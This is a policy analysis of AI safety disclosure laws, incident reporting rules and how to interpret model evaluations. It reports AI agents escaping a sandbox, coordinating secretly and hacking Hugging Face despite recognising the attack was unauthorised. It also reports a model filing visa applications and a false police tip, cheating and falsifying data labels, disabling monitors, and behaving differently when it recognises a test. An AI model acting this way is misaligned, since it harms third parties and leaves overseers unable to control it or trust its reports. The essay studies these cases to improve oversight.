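The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, compares AI companies' conduct with their published policies. In February 2026, it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently over long periods, and that it believed the model couldn't. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" but rejected the Midas Project's reading of it.

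OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May. In September, the Midas Project alleged that the company had violated SB 53 at least three times that year, including with its release of GPT-6 Astra. The group's complaint was that OpenAI had set up risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but the system cards for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra didn't assign a tier in any of the four categories (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

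OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the framework's highest rating. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework does not include an assessment for loss of control.

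The wording of the newer framework partly supports each side. OpenAI could argue that the tiers were optional, since it promises to estimate risks with them only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes the two frameworks as working together. But it also says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers in each category before accepting the remaining risk.

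If OpenAI did this assessment for Astra, SB 53 appears to require a summary of the assessment and its result. If it didn't, it would need to explain how it followed its own framework. OpenAI's replies to Fortune don't make clear whether it did the assessment. The assessment might exist under another name, since the Preparedness Framework covers AI self-improvement, which overlaps with loss of control.

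### Was this a success for disclosure?

The Midas Project made its charge within two weeks of Astra's launch, without a subpoena or an inside source and far sooner than an FTC study could have reported. Tyler Johnston, the watchdog's founder, told Fortune of the developers, "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company must then follow the rules it chose, and anyone can check the parts it has to carry out in public.

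But the Midas Project found a missing rating, which is much easier to spot than a wrong one. If OpenAI had put Astra in Tier 1 without good evidence, the system card might have looked complete, and an outsider would have needed the test results or access to the model to challenge the rating. The missing rating is also only weak evidence about Astra itself. A company might leave out a rating because nobody had done the assessment, but even a careful company might do so because its lawyers thought another document was enough.

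The complaint also puts pressure on OpenAI but doesn't force it to answer. If the attorney general sued and a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. The threat of a lawsuit could be more useful than the fine if the attorney general used it to ask for the missing assessments and the dates staff completed them.

### Making better use of the reports

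SB 53 leaves California with practical choices about how to use the information it collects. *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi (2026) wrote with a team that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advises the state on these choices, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents.

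The Carnegie team recommends that California strengthen the network of organisations that can evaluate models and assess developers' claims. It also wants the state to get enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. The team sees SB 53 as a first step that can produce evidence for later policies. One contributor now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, both of which have a direct interest in the subject.

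Under "trust but verify", companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check the companies' claims. SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. It doesn't expressly empower the Office of Emergency Services to inspect a model or demand the data behind a report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from public documents, though they have to explain the redactions where they can and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The attorney general could seek those versions in an investigation, but someone would first have to suspect that they contained something important.

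Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could publish redacted versions of the reports on internal use that they already have to write for the states. This would take little extra work and would tell readers about models that never reach the market, although the companies would choose what to redact.

States could also share the confidential reports they receive. Narayan proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to send AI companies' safety reports securely to other states, which would require no new legislation. This would be easier for New York than for California because New York's chosen regulator is a financial one. An official in another state could then compare a company's confidential account with its public framework, or notice that the company had described the same risk differently to two states.

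Sharing the reports would be most useful to states that have investigators but no reporting law. Alabama, for example, had to subpoena OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face attack. But each additional recipient increases the chance of a leak, and companies may write more cautiously if they expect many attorneys general to read their reports. Sharing also wouldn't help much if the reports contained only general assurances.

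### Would Congress extend these laws or replace them?

President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that six months later, states were increasingly doing so while Congress had stalled. Federal legislation could add to the states' disclosure duties or override them (preemption).

In September 2026, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford introduced a bill that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold (2026), *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The bill would make it harder for developers to avoid FTC deception cases by promising less.

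Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a separate federal framework for frontier AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry only if it replaced state rules, because a patchwork of laws is costly and confusing.

The patchwork objection is weaker for frontier developers than for AI companies in general. The GW Regulatory Studies Center finds that California, New York and Illinois share definitions and core duties that form a coherent system. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A company can probably use much the same framework in every state, as OpenAI does for California and the EU. The problem would become more serious if states required different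 tests or audits.

Copying SB 53 into federal law would make its requirements harder to update. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California can amend its law fairly easily, while Congress can take years to amend one even when most members agree on the need. It argues that a federal agency should have the authority to change which developers the law covers and what they must report. Without that authority, a federal law that preempts state laws could stop states from fixing a reporting duty that Congress had let go out of date.

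By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode the state laws without imposing an equivalent duty to publish and follow a framework, companies could still publish frameworks voluntarily, and the Midas Project could still compare them with system cards. But California's attorney general could no longer fine a company under SB 53 for violating its own framework.

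## When should developers have to report an incident, and what should they say?

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the attack didn't meet the law's threshold. The attack was a loss-of-control incident, meaning that an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer doesn't stop it in time. OpenAI later published a detailed account, so we can work out what a regulator would have learned under each reporting rule, and when.

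### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a difficult set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer without open internet access. A research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release carried out most of the attack.

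According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on the exercises found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and looked for the answers on other companies' systems. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, then carried on. Others saw the messages and refused to join in.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the attack didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

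Accounts of how long the attack lasted differ because some count the whole campaign and others count only the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, puts the first at about four and a half days and the second at about two and a half. Hugging Face had to correct its own wording on this point.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI says its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that the next day the company connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint instead alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

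OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs much earlier. OpenAI's technical report says that around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. On 5 July, after an internal software service crashed, responders found that someone or something had taken it over with administrator access. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

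OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. A week later it named the software whose flaw the agents had exploited, which Hugging Face hadn't done (Fortune, 2026). It published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The evaluator METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June, so outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's account of them.

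### When does the clock start?

SB 53 gives developers 15 days from the day they discover an incident to report it. The table applies that deadline to four things OpenAI's staff discovered, as if each had been reportable.

| What staff discovered | Date | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | About 26 May | About 10 June |
| A security alert that came from a hacking test | 27 June | 12 July |
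| A takeover of an internal software service | 5 July | 20 July |
| Their own agents' probable attack on Hugging Face | 20 July | 4 August |

A report on the first discovery would have reached California a month before the attack. A report on the second could have arrived while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI went public one day after the fourth discovery, so a shorter deadline for reporting the attack itself would have made no difference. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report, but that deadline helps only if the law covers the early discoveries.

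### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 requires developers to report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, only if it results in death or bodily injury. The agents reached sensitive parts of OpenAI's research systems, but nobody has reported a physical injury. Under the law's wording, a developer wouldn't have to report even the theft of a complete frontier model if nobody was hurt.

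The law also covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk. Hugging Face's losses were probably far below its threshold of $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share price doesn't count as property damage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill.

Loss of control of a frontier model is a separate category. The attack fits the first half of its definition well, but the definition again requires that the incident cause death or bodily injury.

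The last category doesn't require an injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI's agents got round network controls and communicated through channels the company hadn't approved. This happened during an evaluation, but the evaluation was supposed to measure hacking within a sandbox, so the exclusion may not apply.

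*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the attack fell below the threshold. Three of the categories clearly require more harm than occurred. For the fourth, the state could have argued that exploiting a software flaw isn't the same as deceiving the developer, or that the attack didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Neither argument is obviously right. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed.

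Even if the attack had qualified, California might have learned little from the required report. SB 53's reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the state's form to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing the incident, and whether it was associated with internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Reports are exempt from public-records requests.

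### What OpenAI and Wiener wanted to change

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, which it had originally opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also proposed stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

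OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, and the word "could" might extend it to failed attempts. But the definition requires a threat to a third party's information. It wouldn't cover a model that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring or sabotaged its safety research, although an outsider would want to know about both. It probably wouldn't have covered the agents' takeover of the internal software service either, until they used the service to reach someone else's systems.

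Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed the decision to adopt a narrow law. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted the original draft, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It listed incidents such as a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls. Lawyers could still have argued about whether the events of May and June increased the risk enough, but a developer couldn't have dismissed those events just because nobody was injured.

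### The EU's definition and deadlines

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it causes. The harm can be a death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report these incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for companies that have signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic:

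| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when a signatory learns that its model was involved. The signatory must then send updates until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include the chain of events, an analysis of the root cause, and any related near misses that the signatory's monitoring has found. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

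This design is better than California's because it explicitly covers cyberattacks and stolen weights, and because it allows for the fact that a company won't understand an incident in the first few days. OpenAI's full technical report, for example, came out 36 days after its first announcement. Under the Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches, a first report on the attack would have been due by 25 July, though OpenAI could have argued that the Act didn't apply to a research model in testing. The Code also covers near misses only if they are connected to a serious incident. If the agents had never reached Hugging Face, the May and June discoveries wouldn't have required a report.

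### The White House's October mandate

The Trump administration's framework for frontier AI originally had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in September. This changed, at least formally, after Anthropic disclosed some of its own incidents.

On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models in testing had submitted 20 US visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a State Department official who said that officials hadn't processed any of the applications and that the model hadn't compromised any of the department's systems. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. According to *Anthropic Revises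 AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026), Anthropic published a report confirming several incidents and has since revised how it runs its evaluations.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had set up in late September, responded on 9 October that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". It also demanded that Anthropic tell the affected organisations and the public. In its statement, it didn't name a penalty for companies that fail to report or explain how the government would enforce the demand. In early December, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still described the underlying agreement with the companies as nonbinding.

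The visa applications show how a harm threshold can miss useful information. They would probably have fallen below California's threshold because they didn't injure anyone or show an obvious increase in catastrophic risk. But a similar model with access to a bank's website might have done more damage, so a regulator would want to know why a model in testing was filling in government forms and why Anthropic didn't discover the May application until late September.

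The White House mandate covers these events only because it doesn't define "incident". A cautious company could report every odd thing its models do, another could decide that an event without a victim isn't an incident, and both could claim to have complied.

### Reporting attempts as well as harm

A bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to Merken and Scarcella. This kind of trigger would be much more useful for judging alignment-relevant risk because a failed attempt can reveal as much about the model as a successful one. For example, a software flaw partly determined whether the agents' first try at reaching the internet worked, but they would have been just as willing to try without it.

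Escape attempts are common, and developers often provoke them on purpose. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 couldn't complete the task without escaping its sandbox, and it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 100,000 such runs would produce 1,500 attempts. If developers reported each one separately, regulators would struggle to find the few reports they need to read quickly.

A workable rule would probably require developers to send an individual report within days if a model gained access that nobody had given it, or switched off or deceived a monitor, whether or not anyone was harmed. If the limits held during a test designed to attack them, the developer would include the attempt and the number of runs in a regular summary. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report the unapproved internet access in May, while Anthropic could have covered its sandbox tests in one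 line of a table.

### Why incident counts mislead

Suppose one developer examines 80% of its models' runs and finds 80 incidents. Another examines 5% and finds 10. The second looks eight times safer, but a simple correction reverses the order:

estimated total = incidents found ÷ share of runs examined

| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs examined | 80% | 5% |
| Incidents found | 80 | 10 |
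| Estimated total | 100 | 200 |

This assumes that the examined runs are typical and that the developer catches every incident in them. If the second developer's monitoring catches only half the incidents in the runs it examines, the estimate doubles to 400. The number of runs also matters. If the second developer ran ten times as many agents as the first, its estimated rate of incidents per run would still be lower.

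Bonta's complaint alleges more than 80 losses of control during OpenAI's testing. OpenAI replied that every major lab had identified the same problem. The figure alone can't show whether OpenAI is worse than its rivals. If OpenAI found exactly 80 incidents, the estimated total would be 100 if it had examined 80% of its tests, but 1,600 if it had examined 5%. The available part of the complaint doesn't give the share of tests examined, and other companies haven't published counts made the same way.

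In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to unnamed sources. These were cases in which a model took steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, including failed attempts and some tests in which the company was trying to make the model misbehave. Most weren't known to have caused real-world harm. The 80 and the tens of thousands could both be accurate, since a model can do something problematic without its developer losing control.

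Even for the Hugging Face attack, the number of incidents depends on what counts as one. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions and grouped them into roughly 6,280 clusters. Most people call all of this one incident. A company that counted each affected organisation or each agent separately would report a very different number.

The assumption that examined runs are typical can also be badly wrong. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed models had internet access, and found three cases of models breaking into real systems. SecurityWeek reports that it later found a fourth case, from January, in a batch of transcripts it had missed. The search eventually covered 481 million transcripts but found no more cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

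Anthropic started with the tests most likely to contain a break-in. That was a sensible way to find incidents quickly, but it made the first 141,000 transcripts useless for estimating the total. If they had been typical, the larger search should have turned up about 10,000 cases. A regulator therefore needs to know how a developer chose which runs to examine as well as how many it examined.

### What a useful report would contain

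A good incident report would let a reader tell whether the developer's safeguards failed and whether the same thing could happen again. The table lists seven draft fields, filled in for the Hugging Face attack using what OpenAI later published.

| Field | What the report on the attack could have said |
|---|---|
| What the developer told the system to do | Solve hacking exercises inside a sandbox |
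| What the system did | Agents coordinated with each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems |
| What it had permission to do | Use a limited service for installing software. It had no permission to use the open internet or contact other agents |
| How and when anyone detected it | Hugging Face cut off the intrusion on 13 July. An OpenAI alert followed on 19 July |
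| Monitoring coverage | OpenAI's monitors for reading the models' reasoning weren't running on these tests |
| Cause | Training had rewarded some cheating, many exercises seemed impossible, and the network controls had unknown flaws |
| Similar past events | Forbidden internet access in May, an alert on 27 June and the takeover of an internal service by 5 July |

The first three fields belong together because "An agent accessed an external server" could describe a routine download or a serious escape, depending on the agent's instructions and permissions. Together, they also help a regulator distinguish an alignment problem from a staff mistake. If a developer told an agent to test a website but gave it the wrong address, the agent may have done the task as it understood it.

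In the detection field, developers should report who noticed the incident and how long that took. A developer whose own monitor stops an agent within ten minutes has better safeguards than one that learns of the incident from the victim a week later, even if the two agents did the same thing. Where accounts conflict, as OpenAI's and Bonta's do, the regulator can ask the victim for its records.

An incident report should include monitoring coverage, which is the share of a model's activity that people or automated systems examine for misconduct. Developers should give it for both the affected activity and the rest of the company's work. OpenAI says it was already monitoring many training runs and a significant majority of its internal coding agents' work, but not these tests. A reader who knew only that OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning would have been misled about the tests. OpenAI also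 says that its current monitors, had they been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

An incident report is more useful to other developers if it explains the cause in detail, though companies may be tempted to keep it vague or blame a single software bug. OpenAI reported that its models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym exercises, and that those 198 made up 93% of the exercises agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI also found that a training run had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. Other developers can use these details to check their own tests. The Next Web interprets Anthropic's four cases as a problem with how the company and its partners set up evaluations, which would call for a different fix than four separate model failures.

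The field for similar past events is probably the hardest to fill in without revealing poor safeguards. A developer that had ignored earlier warnings would have to list them, leave them out and risk a penalty for a false report, or admit that it hadn't searched. Because the list takes time to compile, the regulator could require the first five fields within a few days and the last two a few weeks later, and require developers to correct any errors.

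### The incentive not to look

The usual objection to incident reporting is that it punishes the companies that look hardest for incidents. In the earlier example, the developer that examined 80% of its runs would have eight times as many incidents to explain to regulators, investors and journalists. It could cut that number within a week by switching off some of its monitors. Anthropic reported the visa applications itself and received a public warning from the White House. Bonta's lawsuit included the count that OpenAI gave his office.

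The task force seems to have taken this objection seriously. On 12 November, it recommended that federal agencies encourage companies to report major security incidents by limiting their regulatory liability for at least 12 months, according to 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), citing an unnamed official. The official said the existing standards for regulatory action might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing information. A month earlier, the task force had warned companies that it wouldn't tolerate delayed notification.

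Aviation once faced a similar problem. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington crashed into a mountain in Virginia after a misunderstanding about when to descend, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a programme for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which can't punish pilots, has run the programme since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details before it adds a report to its database, and under its own rules the FAA can't use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who files within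 ten days can also usually avoid a fine or suspension for an accidental violation.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers now send NASA roughly 100,000 reports a year, and have sent more than two million since the system began. Without protection, many of them would probably not have reported. NASA warns users not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens, because people choose whether to report. Aviation avoids this problem by using the reports mainly to find hazards rather than to rank airlines.

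Some of this could carry over to AI. A body without enforcement powers could collect reports of near misses from developers and warn other developers about a flaw or training method that had caused problems. It could also accept reports directly from engineers, who might mention an incident that their managers would prefer not to classify as one. SB 53 already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but reports under the law go to a state office, and both that office and the attorney general can pass them to other agencies.

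Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, because there are thousands of airline pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. Any expert would have recognised OpenAI from a description of the Hugging Face attack. Developers' protection would have to come mostly from limits on how agencies could use their reports.

Those limits should be narrower than a general cap on liability. The aviation system doesn't protect deliberate violations, and airlines must still report accidents to federal investigators. A similar system for AI could protect a developer that promptly reported forbidden internet access in May, but not one that knew about it, kept testing and reported only after its agents had attacked another company. A cap that covered both developers would remove much of the reason to report early.

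Protecting companies that report incidents wouldn't by itself make them look for incidents. A developer that monitors very little has few near misses to report, so regulators would need to require a minimum level of monitoring, or at least compare how much each developer monitors. If regulators treated low coverage as a problem in itself, a company could no longer improve its record by switching off monitors.

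Large volumes of reports create work for whoever receives them. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Federal investigators found more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 on which helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport, 85 of them especially close. The data existed before the collision, but the FAA hadn't acted on the pattern. California's Office of Emergency Services has to review the incident reports it receives and, from January 2027, produce an anonymised annual summary. But a warning about a flaw like the one OpenAI's agents used would need to reach other developers within days.

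## Which facts about testing help outsiders judge a model?

Developers test their models to find problems before they cause incidents, and they publish the results in model reports. Suppose one of these reports contains the sentence "no concerning behaviour was found". That sentence could be true whether the developer spent a month trying to make the model deceive its overseers or an engineer tried ten prompts one afternoon. It is therefore almost as likely to appear in a report on an unsafe model as in a report on a safe one.

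In Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the company explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. To interpret such a score, a reader needs to know at least:

- the exact version of the model that the developer tested
- the number of trials, and how many different situations they covered
- the model's tools, instructions and reasoning effort, and which safeguards were on
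- the result that would have counted as a failure, and when the developer chose it
- who ran the test, and how long they had
- which tests the developer dropped, changed or ran again
- sample transcripts, including some failures

### How the details change the result

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to see whether other models would do something similar. It gave them extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a honeypot, a tempting but forbidden way to get the answer by attacking a nearby system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gave Sol's rate as 48% on what appears to be the same test. The two rates may come from different effort settings, so developers should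 always report the setting with the rate.

Instructions can matter even more. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some runs it invented fake identities to get harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took malicious actions against outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). A developer could truthfully report either rate, or the zero from OpenAI's honeypot test.

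A reader also needs to know what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had concluded that the model's improved biology results were not enough to trigger the next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have triggered it. He thinks Anthropic usually makes good decisions about its thresholds, but gathers a lot of data and then decides by intuition.

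A developer can also turn a failure into a pass by repeating a test. If a model fails a test 70% of the time, a developer that runs the test five times and reports only the best result has an 83% chance of reporting a pass. Readers can correct for this only if the developer lists all five attempts.

Transcripts let readers check whether an automated grader was right. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the outside tester peralice (2026) looked at runs that a grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. After skimming them, peralice thought the grader had made mistakes, because the model's account of its work seemed honest. On a closer read, peralice found that the numbers in the model's explanation didn't match those in its code. A sample transcript should therefore include what the model did as well as what it told the user.

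### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent trials and the model never misbehaves. If the chance of misbehaviour in each trial is p, the chance of getting no failures at all is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

If the true failure rate were higher than 0.3%, the developer would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. For any large number of trials without a failure, this upper bound on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The table shows how many failures the bound allows if people then run the model ten million times.

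| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures still possible in ten million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 1,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

A model that never misbehaves in 1,000 trials may never misbehave in use, but those trials can't rule out that it would do so as many as 30,000 times in ten million runs. Even that limit holds only if the tests resemble real use.

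Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports in the Astra card that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. A hundred runs were enough to detect the behavior in GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified labels in 36 of them.

The calculation also assumes the trials are independent. A developer might reach 1,000 trials by running 20 scenarios 50 times each. If the model's behaviour depends entirely on the scenario, the developer has only 20 independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 14%. OpenAI's honeypot test used only two planted services, and OpenAI warns that the zero result is limited evidence about other tasks.

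Graders also miss some failures. If a grader catches only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 apparently clean trials doubles to 0.6%. Developers should therefore report how often people checked the grader and how many failures it missed.

Developers can make tests more like real use by basing them on real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final step in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. It flagged no runs by either model in the worst category, misbehaviour as part of a broader misaligned plan. If the monitor catches every such case, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 0.006% for that category, or some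 550 cases in ten million similar tasks.

This is better evidence about everyday work than the honeypot test, because employees had asked for these tasks. OpenAI also tested the simulation's realism by asking another model to identify the original run in each pair. That model wrongly chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. But OpenAI's engineers don't use the model as its customers do, and the company cautions against treating the result as a direct measure of safety outside OpenAI.

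### Does the model know that it's a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If the model behaves differently as a result, a developer could run many trials and still learn little about how it behaves in use.

For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random example from a test as more test-like than a random example from real use. Guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline.

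Developers now also measure how often models show this awareness unprompted. The Astra card includes figures from OpenAI and Apollo, and the Mythos 5.2 system card includes Anthropic's. A critic, cheema (2026), examined the Mythos card in detail in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

| Tests | What the tester measured | Newer model | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's six deception and sabotage environments | Awareness in the model's written reasoning | Astra: 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum effort | GPT-5.5: 27.7%, at the same effort as Astra's 41.1% |
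| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | Awareness in the model's written reasoning | Astra: 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% |
| Anthropic's automated audits | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | Mythos 5.2: 43% | Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32% |

These percentages aren't comparable across rows. Apollo and OpenAI looked for awareness in what the models wrote, while Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state. Anthropic counted an audit only if a judge linked the awareness to something the model chose to do. Within each row, though, the newest model shows the most awareness.

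Readers can't tell from a count of runs in which the model was aware of being tested whether that awareness made it behave better or worse. One of cheema's main complaints about the Mythos 5.2 card is that it gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect. In peralice's test, adding one line that told Fable 5.2 it was in a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut its cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The test used a single honeypot environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

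An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved or worsened its behaviour, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. For example, a model might continue despite a warning because it treats the test as a measure of persistence. Bad test results, like good ones, can therefore mislead readers about how a model behaves in real use.

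Clean trials can be much less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of them. If a developer runs 1,000 trials without a failure, only 500 are evidence of how the model behaves when unobserved, and the upper bound on its failure rate when unobserved doubles to 0.6%. If the model recognises every test, the trials can't set any upper bound. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model often recognised the tests and Apollo had little time.

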